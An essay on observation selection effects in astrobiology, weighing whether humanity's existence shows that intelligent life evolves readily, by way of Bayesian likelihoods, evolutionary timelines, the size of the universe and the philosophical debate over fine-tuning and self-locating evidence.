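# Observation selection effects and the probability that intelligent life evolves

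## The question and the tools needed to answer it

Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life, and intelligent life evolved there. Many people naturally conclude from this one case that intelligence probably evolves on a good share of suitable planets. Whether that follows is a question for probability theory and philosophy as much as for biology, because any intelligent species would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

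Biologists have not settled the question by other means. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates of how often life begins on a planet and how often it becomes complex, and found that each set spans 100 orders of magnitude. They also recall an exchange between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr pointed out that only humans, out of some 50 billion species on Earth, evolved intelligence, and he took this to suggest that the odds are very low. Sagan answered that many unlikely paths to an outcome can together make it likely. He added that if we can extrapolate from Earth at all, we should expect it to be an average planet, and if we can't, Mayr's argument fails too.

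### The per-planet probability

Mayr counted species, whereas the quantity at issue here concerns planets. It is the per-planet probability, or p: the chance that a given Earth-like planet produces human-level intelligence while it stays habitable. A minute chance per species is compatible with a large p, since a planet makes many attempts. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability ε, the chance of at least one success is

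1 − (1 − ε)^N,

a formula on which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, rely repeatedly. With ε at one in 50 billion and 50 billion attempts, it comes to about 63 per cent. Species are not really independent attempts and nobody knows ε, but the sum is enough to show that Mayr's count leaves p wide open.

The same formula, with planets as the attempts, separates three claims that people often confuse: that p is high, that intelligence is common in a typical galaxy, and that intelligence exists somewhere else. Suppose a galaxy holds a billion Earth-like planets. If p is one in a million, intelligence is rare on any single planet, but the average galaxy produces it a thousand times. If p is one in 10^15, only about one galaxy in a million produces it, and humanity is almost certainly alone in the Milky Way. Even then, the third claim holds. Frank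 and Sullivan, whose estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, argue that humanity has company in the observable universe as long as p is above roughly one in 10^24. Given enough planets, a high p therefore implies the other two claims, but neither of them implies a high p. Anyone who infers that intelligence evolves easily because it must exist elsewhere is ignoring more than twenty orders of magnitude of possible values for p.

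We can also write p as the chance that life begins, times the chance that complex cells arise where life has begun, times the chance that animals arise where there are complex cells, and so on up to intelligence. Brewer and colleagues call the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilisations, the most famous example of such a chain in astrobiology. No factor can exceed one, so p cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Proof that one step is nearly impossible would therefore show that p is close to zero, but p would remain uncertain if we only knew that one step was easy.

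### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift someone's confidence from one hypothesis to another. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose that astronomers pick an Earth-like planet at random and send a probe there. On the hypothesis Common, p is one half; on the hypothesis Rare, it is one in a thousand. The astronomers at first think Rare is a hundred times more probable than Common, so the odds on Common are 1 to 100. The probe finds a civilisation, which had a probability of 1/2 on Common and 1/1,000 on Rare, so the likelihood ratio is 500. The new odds are 500 to 100, or 5 to 1, and the astronomers should now be about 83 per cent confident in Common. If the probe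 had found nothing, the ratio would have been close to one half and the odds would have fallen only to about 1 to 200. When evidence is equally probable on both hypotheses, however striking it is, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Since p could take any value between 0 and 1, *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) starts from a prior, which spreads confidence over all the possible values. After a success on a planet chosen at random, the weight on each value of p is multiplied by that value, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. For example, someone very unsure about p might give equal weight to every factor of ten between 10^−100 and 1, much as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do for the speed of single evolutionary transitions. She would start with a 1 per cent chance that p is above one in ten, and one success would raise that to 90 per cent.

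The main difficulty in inferring from Earth that intelligent life is likely to evolve on similar planets is that Earth was not chosen at random. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved. The usual objection is that the inference generalises from a sample of one, but even a single planet would provide strong evidence if it were chosen at random.

### Selection effects

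A selection effect is a bias that arises when the method of collecting data favours some cases over others. The textbook case is the 1936 election survey by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries. It forecast a large win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, support for Roosevelt was strongest among the poor, who often had neither a telephone nor a car. Uneven response rates made the error worse. In terms of Bayes' rule, a Landon lead among people with telephones or cars was fairly probable whether or not he led in the country, so the likelihood ratio was far closer to 1 than the magazine supposed. More replies of the same kind would not have helped, and George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with a sample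 a thousandth the size.

Bostrom borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington in which someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, with a net that cannot hold smaller ones. The catch would have looked the same whether or not the pond was full of small fish, so the likelihood ratio for those two possibilities is exactly 1.

Ordinary selection effects come from the way evidence is collected, such as through an instrument or a mailing list. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where an observer exists to gather it, so a better instrument can't remove it. Bostrom quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple who looks at a picture of sailors who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and asks where the painter put those who drowned after their vows. That is an ordinary selection effect, since people on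 shore could have noticed who failed to come home. A telescope search for life on other planets also has biases, but the searchers would exist whatever they found. The special difficulty concerns evidence from the planet on which the observers themselves arose.

More cases of the same sort would not solve this problem. Bostrom imagines a pollster who telepathically asks every intelligent species in the cosmos only whether intelligence evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes whatever the value of p (those born in space colonies can answer for their ancestors). The survey would be informative only if the pollster also knew how many species had replied and how many planets there were.

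Writers accept Bayes' rule but disagree about what likelihood ratio to assign to the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth. The likelihoods in that ratio could be the chance that intelligence evolves on at least one planet, which is close to 1 in a large enough universe even if p is tiny, or the chance that it evolves on this particular planet. This choice largely decides the answer, and the arguments for each option need separate treatment.

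### A timetable of the transitions

Besides the fact that intelligence appeared, Earth's history includes the dates of the main transitions that led to it, and some of that evidence may be informative despite the selection effect. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight publications that propose "hard steps", transitions so improbable that they would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. All eight list the origin of life and the origin of humans, six list complex cells, five list photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and four list animals. The timetable below covers these transitions and the first oceans.

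The dates come from rocks and genes. Geologists read fossils and chemical traces in old rocks. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reviews this record for the first half of Earth's history, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) reviews it for the later changes in air and climate. Geneticists use molecular clocks. They count the differences between the genes of living species, use dated fossils to estimate how fast such differences build up, and calculate when the species last shared an ancestor. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact* (Moody and colleagues) uses this method to date the most recent ancestor shared by everything now alive. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to date the assembly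 of the complex cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up plants, fungi and animals.

| Event | Billions of years ago | Basis and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans | 4.4 to 4.2 | Range used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues; some geologists question the oldest dates |
| Life | Between 4.3 and 3.5 | Westall reports abundant traces from 3.5 and tenuous ones at 3.8 to 3.7; Moody and colleagues put the common ancestor at 4.33 to 4.09 |
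| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 3.2 to 2.8 | Most of the rock evidence, according to Westall; some molecular clocks give up to 3.8; oxygen built up in the air at about 2.45 |
| Complex cells | 1.8 to 1.7 | Last common ancestor, according to Kay and colleagues; the process began much earlier |
| Animals | 0.8 to 0.6 | Watson puts the separation of the lineage at about 0.8; large animals follow in the Ediacaran period |
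| Humans | 0.0003 to 0.0002 | Age of *Homo sapiens*; the doubt is negligible on this scale |
| End of conditions for complex life | 0.8 to 1.9 from now | Lower figure from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, upper from Mills and colleagues |

The early entries are the least certain. The case for oceans 4.4 billion years ago rests on zircons, tiny durable crystals whose oxygen isotopes point to contact with liquid water, but *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* notes that more recent studies have questioned the dating. Westall also reports a new date for the collision that formed the Moon, 4.36 billion years ago, which is about 150 million years later than older estimates. An ocean that already existed is unlikely to have survived the collision. A new one could have formed quickly, since *The Emergence of an Urable Earth* reviews models in which water often condenses within a few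 million years once the molten surface cools. But *The Archean atmosphere* gives a median estimate of about 4.3 billion years ago for the last impact large enough to boil away the whole ocean. Depending on which dates one accepts, the gap between the first lasting ocean and the first life could be anywhere from almost nothing to 900 million years.

Complex cells took more than a billion years to evolve, and the date in the table marks the end of that process. Kay and colleagues find that the host lineage split from its nearest known relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago and had many complex features before it took in the bacteria that became mitochondria, the cell's power units, by about 2.2 billion years ago. The table's date is fairly firm. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* uses a much larger sample of species and gives a date of about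 1.78 billion years ago, although this moves to 2.05 billion if one disputed fossil really is a red alga.

The last row matters as much as the others because p is the probability of something happening within a limited time. The Sun brightens as it ages, which warms the Earth. Warmth speeds up the weathering of silicate rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) recounts that a first estimate in 1982 gave plants another 100 million years, and one in 1992 raised this to 900 million because plants such as maize need very little carbon dioxide. If weathering responds only weakly to warmth, however, the carbon dioxide lasts and heat kills the plants instead, much later. On this basis, *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) estimates 1.6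 to 1.86 billion years. Using a three-dimensional climate model, Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate 1.35 billion years if plants starve at the conventional carbon dioxide threshold and up to 1.87 billion if heat is the limit. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) adds weathering on the sea floor and random swings in volcanic gas, and still finds that plants are likely to last more than a billion years.

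The shorter estimates still matter because animals have stricter requirements than plants. Ozaki and Reinhard calculate in *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) that oxygen will fall below 1 per cent of its present level in about 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion. Their result depends partly on plants running short of carbon dioxide, an assumption that the newer work weakens. In one climate model, a runaway greenhouse effect begins after 1.1 billion years and leads to the loss of the oceans.

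Adding these figures to the age of the oceans gives Earth a habitable window of 5.0 to 6.3 billion years, the period in which it can support complex life or its ancestors. Humans appeared after 69 to 85 per cent of this window had passed, which is later than the halfway point the physicist Brandon Carter used in his 1983 argument that intelligence is rare.

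## Why a large universe weakens the inference

The main argument against inferring a high p from our own existence starts from the number of planets:

1. The universe contains a very large number, N, of planets on which intelligence could evolve.
2. If N is large enough, intelligence almost certainly evolves on at least one of them, even if p is tiny.
3. Observers arise only on planets where intelligence evolved.
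4. So, whether p is large or tiny, there are almost certainly observers, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet of origin.
5. Our finding that it evolved on ours therefore does little to show whether p is large or tiny.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and in the other only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, new civilisations would find that evolution had produced their ancestors. The step from 4 to 5 assumes that our evidence is only that intelligence evolved on some planet, an assumption critics deny. The earlier steps depend on how N compares with p.

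### The arithmetic

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, estimate N for the observable universe. They start with 2 × 10^22 stars and assume that nearly all have planets, with an average of 0.2 planets per star at a distance where water could be liquid. That gives 4 × 10^21 planets, which we can round up to 10^22.

The chance that at least one planet succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), so this chance depends only on Np, the expected number of successes. The last two columns of the table give the likelihood ratio in favour of p = 0.1 over the value of p in each row, first given that a randomly chosen planet succeeded and then given that at least one planet did.

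| p | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Ratio, random planet | Ratio, some planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^21 | practically 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^−10 | 10^12 | practically 1 | 10^9 | 1 |
| 10^−20 | 100 | practically 1 | 10^19 | 1 |
| 10^−22 | 1 | 0.63 | 10^21 | 1.6 |
| 10^−30 | 10^−8 | 10^−8 | 10^29 | 10^8 |

Someone who treats Earth as a random planet will conclude that our existence favours p = 0.1 over p = 10^−20 by a factor of 10^19. If the evidence is only that intelligence exists somewhere, it doesn't favour either value. That evidence counts only against values of p well below 1/N, and in an infinite universe it doesn't count against any value above zero.

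Suppose again that someone gives equal weight to every factor of ten between 10^−100 and 1. When she learned of a success on a random planet, she became 90 per cent confident that p is above one in ten. If she learns instead that at least one of 10^22 planets succeeded, she is only about 4.5 per cent confident. She can discard nearly all the values below 10^−22, but her confidence stays evenly spread over the 22 factors of ten that remain. She should therefore think it about as likely as not that p is below 10^−11, in which case an average galaxy produces less than one civilisation in its whole history.

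Brewer and colleagues derive the same likelihood from a model of a particular observer, Alice. If the universe contains M observers, the chance that one of them has exactly Alice's memories is proportional to M. The chance that a random draw from the M observers then picks Alice is 1/M. The two factors cancel, leaving only the chance that at least one observer exists. Without the random draw, Alice's existence would strongly favour a high p, so the result depends on a disputed rule about how to count observers.

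The product Np also shows that Frank and Sullivan's threshold for other civilisations to exist in the observable universe is too low. At their exact figure of p = 2.5 × 10^−24, the expected number of civilisations is 0.01, so others would be very unlikely. They become likely only when p is above about 2.5 × 10^−22, the value at which Frank and Sullivan expect one civilisation.

The formula treats planets as independent attempts with the same chance of success. If the chance varies between planets, we can use the average p, and the result hardly changes. But an obstacle common to all planets could matter a great deal. For example, if the laws of chemistry made p exactly zero, intelligent life would not evolve however many planets there were.

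### How large the universe is

The observable universe is the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us, a sphere with a radius of about 46 billion light-years. Nothing suggests that space ends there. Astronomers can learn something about the full extent of space by measuring its curvature. If space is closed, meaning it curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, its volume is finite, and weaker curvature means a larger volume.

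*How flat can you get?* (2009) used this method to set a lower limit on the size of the universe of about five Hubble spheres, a unit of volume comparable to the observable universe. *Applications of Bayesian model averaging* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2011) raised the limit to 251 by averaging over several models of the universe. The higher figure depends more on prior assumptions, because the average assigns much of the probability to models in which space is infinite.

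Later measurements have not settled whether space curves. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), most are compatible with flat space. The main exception is the Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, which on its own leans towards closed space. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) gives a curvature parameter of −0.0087 from the microwave background alone, with an uncertainty of about 0.006. Negative values mean closed space. Adding data from DESI, a large galaxy survey, brings the result closer to zero.

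Some combinations of data mildly favour open space, which in its simplest form is infinite. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a preference of 2.4 standard deviations, which drops below 2 with a different analysis of the background radiation. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) finds a preference of about 2 standard deviations, which it describes as consistent with flat space. Chance alone produces deviations of this size fairly often.

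Even if space is closed, the argument about p changes little. A curvature of −0.0087 would make the universe roughly two hundred times the volume we can observe, which would lower 1/N only to about 10^−24. To conclude that the universe is infinite, we must assume that space is exactly flat or open, and no measurement can establish exact flatness. We must also assume that space doesn't join up with itself, since even a flat space can be finite if a traveller who leaves on one side returns on the other. Finally, we must assume that matter continues in much the same way beyond the horizon. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that measurements of curvature already assume a universe that is uniform on large scales.

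The case for a universe much larger than the observable part comes mainly from inflation, the theory that space expanded exponentially for a tiny fraction of a second at the start. Most cosmologists accept it because it explains why distant regions look so alike and why space is so nearly flat. According to Totani (2019), *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, inflation must have stretched space by a factor of at least e^60 to explain those observations. If it had stopped there, the uniform region would be about as large as the observable universe. Totani considers this coincidence unlikely and expects inflation to have lasted at least twice as long. If it lasted twice as long, the region would be e^60 times wider and 10^78 times larger in volume, with about 10^100 stars. If it lasted three times as long as necessary, there would be about 10^178 stars.

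No one has measured how long inflation lasted, so these numbers depend on a judgement about which durations are plausible. Many versions of the theory imply eternal inflation, in which inflation always continues somewhere and produces infinitely many regions like ours. Totani considers this theoretically likely but difficult to confirm by observation.

The argument about p doesn't require certainty about the size of the universe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the universe contains 10^22 planets and that it contains 10^99, whatever the value of p. If p is 10^−30, the chance of intelligence somewhere is 10^−8 in the smaller universe and practically 1 in the larger one, so on average it is about one half. The likelihood ratio favouring p = 0.1 over p = 10^−30 is therefore about 2, compared with 10^8 if only the smaller universe were possible. If the larger universe had only a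 1 per cent chance, the ratio would still be only about 100. The "one in 10^1000" scenario needs a far larger universe. On Totani's reasoning, inflation would have to last about 13 or 14 times the minimum to produce 10^1000 stars.

### Chance and the origin of life

Totani and, before him, the biologist Eugene Koonin used the size of the universe to address a problem about abiogenesis. Natural selection needs something that copies itself, so it can't explain how the first such thing arose. Many biologists think it was a strand of RNA, a chain molecule that can store information and also speed up chemical reactions. Chains of fewer than 25 units have no specific function, and Totani writes that there is reasonable hope of finding a self-copier above 40 to 60 units. When he wrote, the RNA-copying strands that laboratories had made were all longer than 100 units. Experiments on how chains might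 have formed before life had conclusively produced chains of only about 10 units.

Totani asks what would happen if chains grew only by the random addition of one unit at a time. The number of chains then falls with length l roughly as 1/l!. Each position can hold any of four units, so in his basic case only one chain in 4^l has the right sequence. The expected number of origins of life among S stars is therefore

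S × C / (l! × 4^l).

C covers everything else. Totani assumes 0.1 habitable planets per star, 10^25 units available on each planet and one round of growth a year for 500 million years. He also assumes that a working chain always leads to life. Together these make C about 5 × 10^32. Setting the expected number to one gives the longest working chain that we should expect to form in a region of a given size:

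| Region | Stars | Length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| One planetary system | 1 | 21 |
| A galaxy | 10^11 | 27 |
| Observable universe | 10^22 | 32 |
| Inflation lasts twice the minimum | 10^100 | 66 |
| Three times | 10^178 | 97 |
| Four times | 10^256 | 127 |

A chain of 40 units would require 10^39 stars, so the chance of one forming anywhere in the observable universe would be about 10^−17. Our existence would therefore be strong evidence that life began in some easier way if the universe ended at our horizon, but not in the larger universes in the table.

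C could be wrong by more than ten orders of magnitude, but this matters little to the claim that inflation provides enough stars. An error of 10^10 in C changes the required number of stars by the same factor, while doubling the length of inflation multiplies the number available by 10^78. The claim that life is rare within the observable universe is much less secure. In one variation, where a fifth of the chains survive each round and keep growing over five rounds, a chain of 42 units becomes likely within the observable universe. Totani also accepts that some unknown chemical process may build chains much faster than random addition.

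As the necessary length rises from 21 to 32 units, the number of stars rises from 1 to 10^22. It would be a coincidence if the length fell in that narrow band, so he expects life to begin either many times on a typical habitable planet or almost never. He leans towards almost never because nobody has found signs of more than one origin on Earth or produced one in a laboratory. Finding no second origin on Earth is weak evidence, however, since existing organisms would probably consume the ingredients.

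Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, gives chance a much larger role. Modern cells copy their genes with proteins and build those proteins with a complex translation system, which itself seems to be a product of long evolution. Koonin suggests that a primitive version of the whole system arose by chance. He estimates that it needed at least 1,800 units: 1,000 for the core of the translation machinery, 300 for ten adaptor molecules and 500 for the instructions to make a copying protein. Even with generous assumptions, he puts the chance of this happening in the observable universe below 10^−1018. His proposal therefore requires an infinite or nearly infinite universe, and a finite number of possible histories for any finite region, so that every possible history occurs somewhere.

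Koonin and Totani disagree about shorter chains because Koonin assumes that chains of any length form at the same rate, which he calls a gross overestimate, while Totani accounts for longer chains being much rarer. Koonin calculates that chance could produce a particular chain of about 102 units in the observable universe, compared with 32 in Totani's calculation.

### Whether a large universe excuses any theory

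Two reviewers, whose comments were published with Koonin's paper, objected that his reasoning could explain anything. David Krakauer wrote that if an infinite universe makes every possible event certain, we might as well say that all of life's complexity appeared in a single step. Eric Bapteste complained that Koonin appeals to an infinite universe for the one problem he can't solve, then stops as soon as he can appeal to natural selection instead. Someone with a different unsolved problem could use an infinite universe in the same way.

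Koonin replied that an infinite universe does contain complex organisms that formed by pure chance, but that they are vastly outnumbered by organisms that evolved from a simpler start. We should therefore assume that chance produced only the simplest system capable of evolving. Under the assumptions of his own calculation, a chain of 100 units would arise by chance about 10^1020 times as often as the 1,800-unit system. If such a short chain were enough to start evolution, nearly all observers would descend from one, however large the universe was, unless the later steps were almost as improbable as the 1,800-unit system. He accepts that his boldest proposal would fail if researchers showed how evolution could begin with something simpler, or if astronomers found that life had begun independently on several planets within our view.

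The selection effect also applies only to what observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by sound. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent and on 100 per cent of the planets that have observers like us. Observers can exist without echolocating animals, so most would find none on their planet if the first figure were right. Finding them on Earth therefore makes the second figure 100 times as probable as the first. By contrast, even if the origin of life and the evolution of nervous systems were extremely improbable, every observer would still find that they had happened.

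A large universe is not evidence of improbability, even for the steps that observers need. Laboratory work on the origin of life can still raise or lower our estimate of their probability. Krakauer is right that Koonin's cosmology can't replace a mechanism. It only removes the objection that a very improbable origin of life would make our existence a miracle.

A large enough universe also creates a more general difficulty, because every possible observation is made somewhere in it, including by scientists whose instruments mislead them by chance. If our evidence were only that someone had obtained a certain result, no experiment could count against a theory that allowed that result. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that in such a universe we must reason from the fact that we are making this particular observation. Anyone who reasons this way about experiments needs a reason to treat evolution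 differently and count only the fact that intelligence evolved on some planet, rather than that it evolved on ours.

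## Whether the evidence is about some planet or this one

A serious logical objection to the large-universe argument is that it leaves out part of what we know. We know that intelligence evolved on this planet, which is more specific than knowing that it evolved somewhere. The chance that it evolves on this planet is p, however many other planets there are, so our existence again favours p = 0.1 over p = 10^−20 by a factor of 10^19.

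The objection rests on the principle that we shouldn't replace a specific fact with a vaguer one that follows from it. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, gives the example of someone who feels sick and wonders whether this shows that a man called Adam got drunk last night. Hearing only that somebody was sick would give her some evidence about Adam, but knowing that she is the sick person gives her none, even though it is still true that somebody is sick.

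*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) describes a case in which a fair coin determines what three people see. If it lands heads, one person sees a red light and two see a green one. If tails, two see red and one sees green. Anyone who sees red should think tails twice as likely as heads. But somebody sees red either way, so knowing only that would leave them at even odds. This shows that we can't always reduce our evidence to the fact that somebody has it. It doesn't show that the right likelihood for evolution is p, because the same three people exist whichever way the coin lands, whereas the number of observers in the universe depends on p.

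### Fine-tuned constants and the inverse gambler's fallacy

Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with the constants of nature, which are numbers that physicists can measure but can't derive from theory, such as the masses of particles. Some of these constants appear to be fine-tuned for life, meaning life could not have existed if their values had been slightly different. One explanation is a multiverse, a huge collection of universes with different constants. Nearly all of them would be lifeless, but a few would have the right constants by chance, and observers could exist only in those.

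In 1987 Ian Hacking objected that inferring a long series of earlier universes from fine-tuning commits what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. In his example, a gambler who wants to bet on how many times the dice have been rolled that evening waits to see the next roll. It is a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls before it. But the chance of a double six on that roll was 1 in 36 whether it was the first of the evening or the hundredth. Learning only that a double six came up at some time that evening would have been evidence of many rolls, since the chance of that is 1 in 36 with one roll and about 94 per cent with a hundred.

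White extends the objection to universes that exist at the same time as ours. He calls our universe α and supposes that its constants could have taken any of n equally probable sets of values, only one of which allows life. The chance that α allows life is then 1/n however many other universes there are, so he concludes that fine-tuning is no evidence for them.

Both sides of the multiverse debate take the chance of life in a single universe to be tiny, but they disagree about whether other universes exist. Astronomers have observed thousands of planets around other stars and have good reason to expect vastly more, but nobody knows p. Since no one needs to infer other planets from life on Earth, no one commits Hacking's fallacy. White's likelihood, however, applies to planets too. If the chance of life in α doesn't depend on the number of universes, the chance of intelligence on Earth is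 p regardless of the number of planets, and our existence strongly favours a high p. A philosopher who rejects the inference to a multiverse for this reason should also reject the large-universe argument.

Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, considers whether the case of planets could settle the debate about universes. Earth's mass, distance from the Sun and chemical composition also seem fine-tuned for life, but few people find this puzzling. Most would explain that there are many planets and that we could only have found ourselves on a suitable one. Someone who agrees with White can reply that other planets did nothing to make this one suitable, and that Earth was lucky. Since everyone already knows there are many planets, both sides can agree that Earth's suitability doesn't call for a special law of physics or a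 designer. Friederich concludes that the lack of controversy comes from this independent knowledge and doesn't show that either side has the logic right. He suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not determine an answer.

The practical agreement doesn't extend to p. Astronomers can measure the sizes and orbits of other planets, so they can find out how unusual Earth is in those respects without reasoning from our existence. They can't yet do the same for intelligence, so an estimate of p still depends on who is right about the logic.

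### The firing squad and the fishing net

The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces fifty trained marksmen. They all fire, and he survives. His survival is excellent evidence that they missed on purpose, and the fact that he wouldn't be there to think about it if they hadn't all missed doesn't weaken that evidence. Suppose he had put the chance of a plot to spare him at one in a million, and that each marksman misses by accident one time in ten. The chance that all fifty miss by accident is 10^−50, so he should now think a plot 10^44 times more probable than an accident.

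The situation is similar to fishing with Eddington's net, which can't hold fish shorter than six inches. If the pond contains a million fish and the fisherman keeps trying until he catches one, it will be long whether half the fish are long or only a thousandth are. His catch is therefore almost no evidence of how common long fish are.

The prisoner was a particular person before the marksmen fired and would have died if they had hit him, but nobody had picked out the fish before the net caught it. The same events can provide either kind of evidence. Suppose a country carries out a million executions, each by three marksmen who each miss by accident one time in ten. If the marksmen shoot to kill, about a thousand prisoners survive by luck. If they have secret orders to miss, every prisoner survives. A prisoner who survives has evidence of 1,000 to 1 for the secret orders, because the other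 executions did not improve his chances. A reporter who asks to meet one survivor learns almost nothing from his being alive, because she would have met a survivor in either case.

Our position resembles the reporter's in one important way, which is that we single out the planet because of the outcome. Although Earth existed before intelligence evolved on it, nobody chose it in advance and waited to see what would happen. We single it out only because we are on it, and if intelligence had evolved only on other planets, their inhabitants would have singled out those instead. But the reporter existed independently of the outcome and went looking for a planet where evolution had succeeded, whereas we didn't exist until intelligence evolved here. The analogy therefore can't settle the question by itself.

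Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, defends the inference to a multiverse by arguing that it depends on the procedure that selects a universe for observation. He imagines an urn that contains one or two balls, each equally likely to be large or small, and has a hole that only small balls fit through. A small ball has a 1/2 chance of coming out if the urn contains one ball and a 3/4 chance if it contains two, so seeing a small ball come out is evidence that the urn contains two. Klaas Landsman, who sides with White, replies with an example in which each urn holds a single ball and the observer can draw from only one fixed urn. Her chance of getting a small ball is 1/2 however many other urns there are.

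We can adapt both examples to the question about p by imagining a hundred balls and asking whether half or only a tenth of them are likely to be small. A small ball is almost certain to come out of Bradley's urn either way, so seeing one gives us practically no evidence. Drawing a small ball from Landsman's fixed urn favours one half over one tenth by 5 to 1.

According to Friederich, the choice between the two examples depends on whether it is rational to reason as if we could have lived in a different universe. For planets, the corresponding question is whether we could have found ourselves on a different one. In one sense we couldn't, since each of us came from a particular egg on Earth. The philosopher Philip Goff's blog post *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives an example of this kind. Jane exists because an IVF doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise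 an egg and got five sixes. Her doctor would have been no more likely to roll five sixes if many other doctors had also been rolling dice.

### What "this planet" refers to

But facts about Jane's origin may not determine what probabilities she should use. Isaacs and colleagues accept White's principle that we should use our specific evidence, but they deny that he has found its probability. They imagine either one universe, labelled Universe One, or two, labelled Universe One and Universe Two. Nobody inside a universe can read its label. Roger lives in Universe One and calls his universe α. The physical chance that Universe One contains life is 1/n, but Roger doesn't know that α is Universe One, so he can't simply use 1/n as his probability that α contains life.

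They show the gap more clearly with another name, β, which refers to Universe One if Universe One contains life or is the only universe, and otherwise to Universe Two. Suppose β is in fact Universe One and n is 10. The physical chance that β contains life is then 10 per cent. But if there are two universes, anyone who understands the name should give "β contains life" a probability of 19 per cent, because the sentence is true if either universe contains life.

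"This planet" could work in a similar way, since we use it for whichever planet we are on. The physical chance that this particular ball of rock would produce intelligence is p, but that doesn't determine whether we should give probability p or some other probability to the claim that the planet we are on produced intelligence. Isaacs and colleagues describe the correct probability for α as difficult to determine. In a 2003 postscript, White stopped using the name and restated his argument in the first person. My observation of life is evidence for other universes, he wrote, only if they make it more likely that I would observe life.

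Isaacs and colleagues test this version against three rules for reasoning from one's own position. One rule uses only the fact that somebody has your evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers in your situation, while the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) treats you as a random sample from all observers. In their example, there is either one universe or four, and each is a room in one of four colours with a 10 per cent chance of containing an observer. Finding yourself in a black room favours four universes by a factor of about 3.8 on the "somebody" rule, 4 on SIA and 3.4 on SSA. On White's view, the factor would be 1.

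They also prove that a wide range of other rules must lead to the same conclusion, at least when the number of universes is below 1 divided by the chance of life in each. They assume that the universes are independent and have the same chance of life, and that our evidence depends only on what happens in our own universe. If the chance of life in each universe is 10 per cent, the probability that exactly one universe contains life is 10 per cent with one universe and 18 per cent with two. If an extra, empty universe makes no difference to our evidence, the evidence must therefore favour two universes over one.

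These results count against White's view of the multiverse, but they don't refute the inference to a high p, as applying the same rules to planets shows. Suppose there are N = 10^22 planets with at most one observer each, and let q be the tiny chance that a given observer has exactly your memories and experiences. The table gives the likelihood on each view and the ratio in favour of p = 0.1 over p = 10^−20.

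| View | Likelihood | Ratio for p | Can our existence favour more worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's | p | 10^19 | No |
| Somebody has your exact evidence | 1 − (1 − pq)^N | 10^19 | Yes |
| SIA | Npq | 10^19 | Yes |
| SSA | q × (1 − (1 − p)^N) | 1 | Yes |

White's view and SIA conflict about the number of worlds but agree about p. The "somebody" rule also gives the high ratio, because even 10^21 observers are very unlikely to include one with exactly your memories, and every additional observer is another chance of a match. Only SSA gives the result of the large-universe argument. Defending that argument requires a reason to treat ourselves as a random sample from whatever observers there are, because the fact that somebody would exist either way is not enough.

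Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, argues that the proof fails whether or not we assign prior probability to being in uninhabited places. If we don't, a lone universe is certain to be inhabited according to the prior, whatever the physical chance of life. If we do, adding an empty universe matters after all, because we might have been located there.

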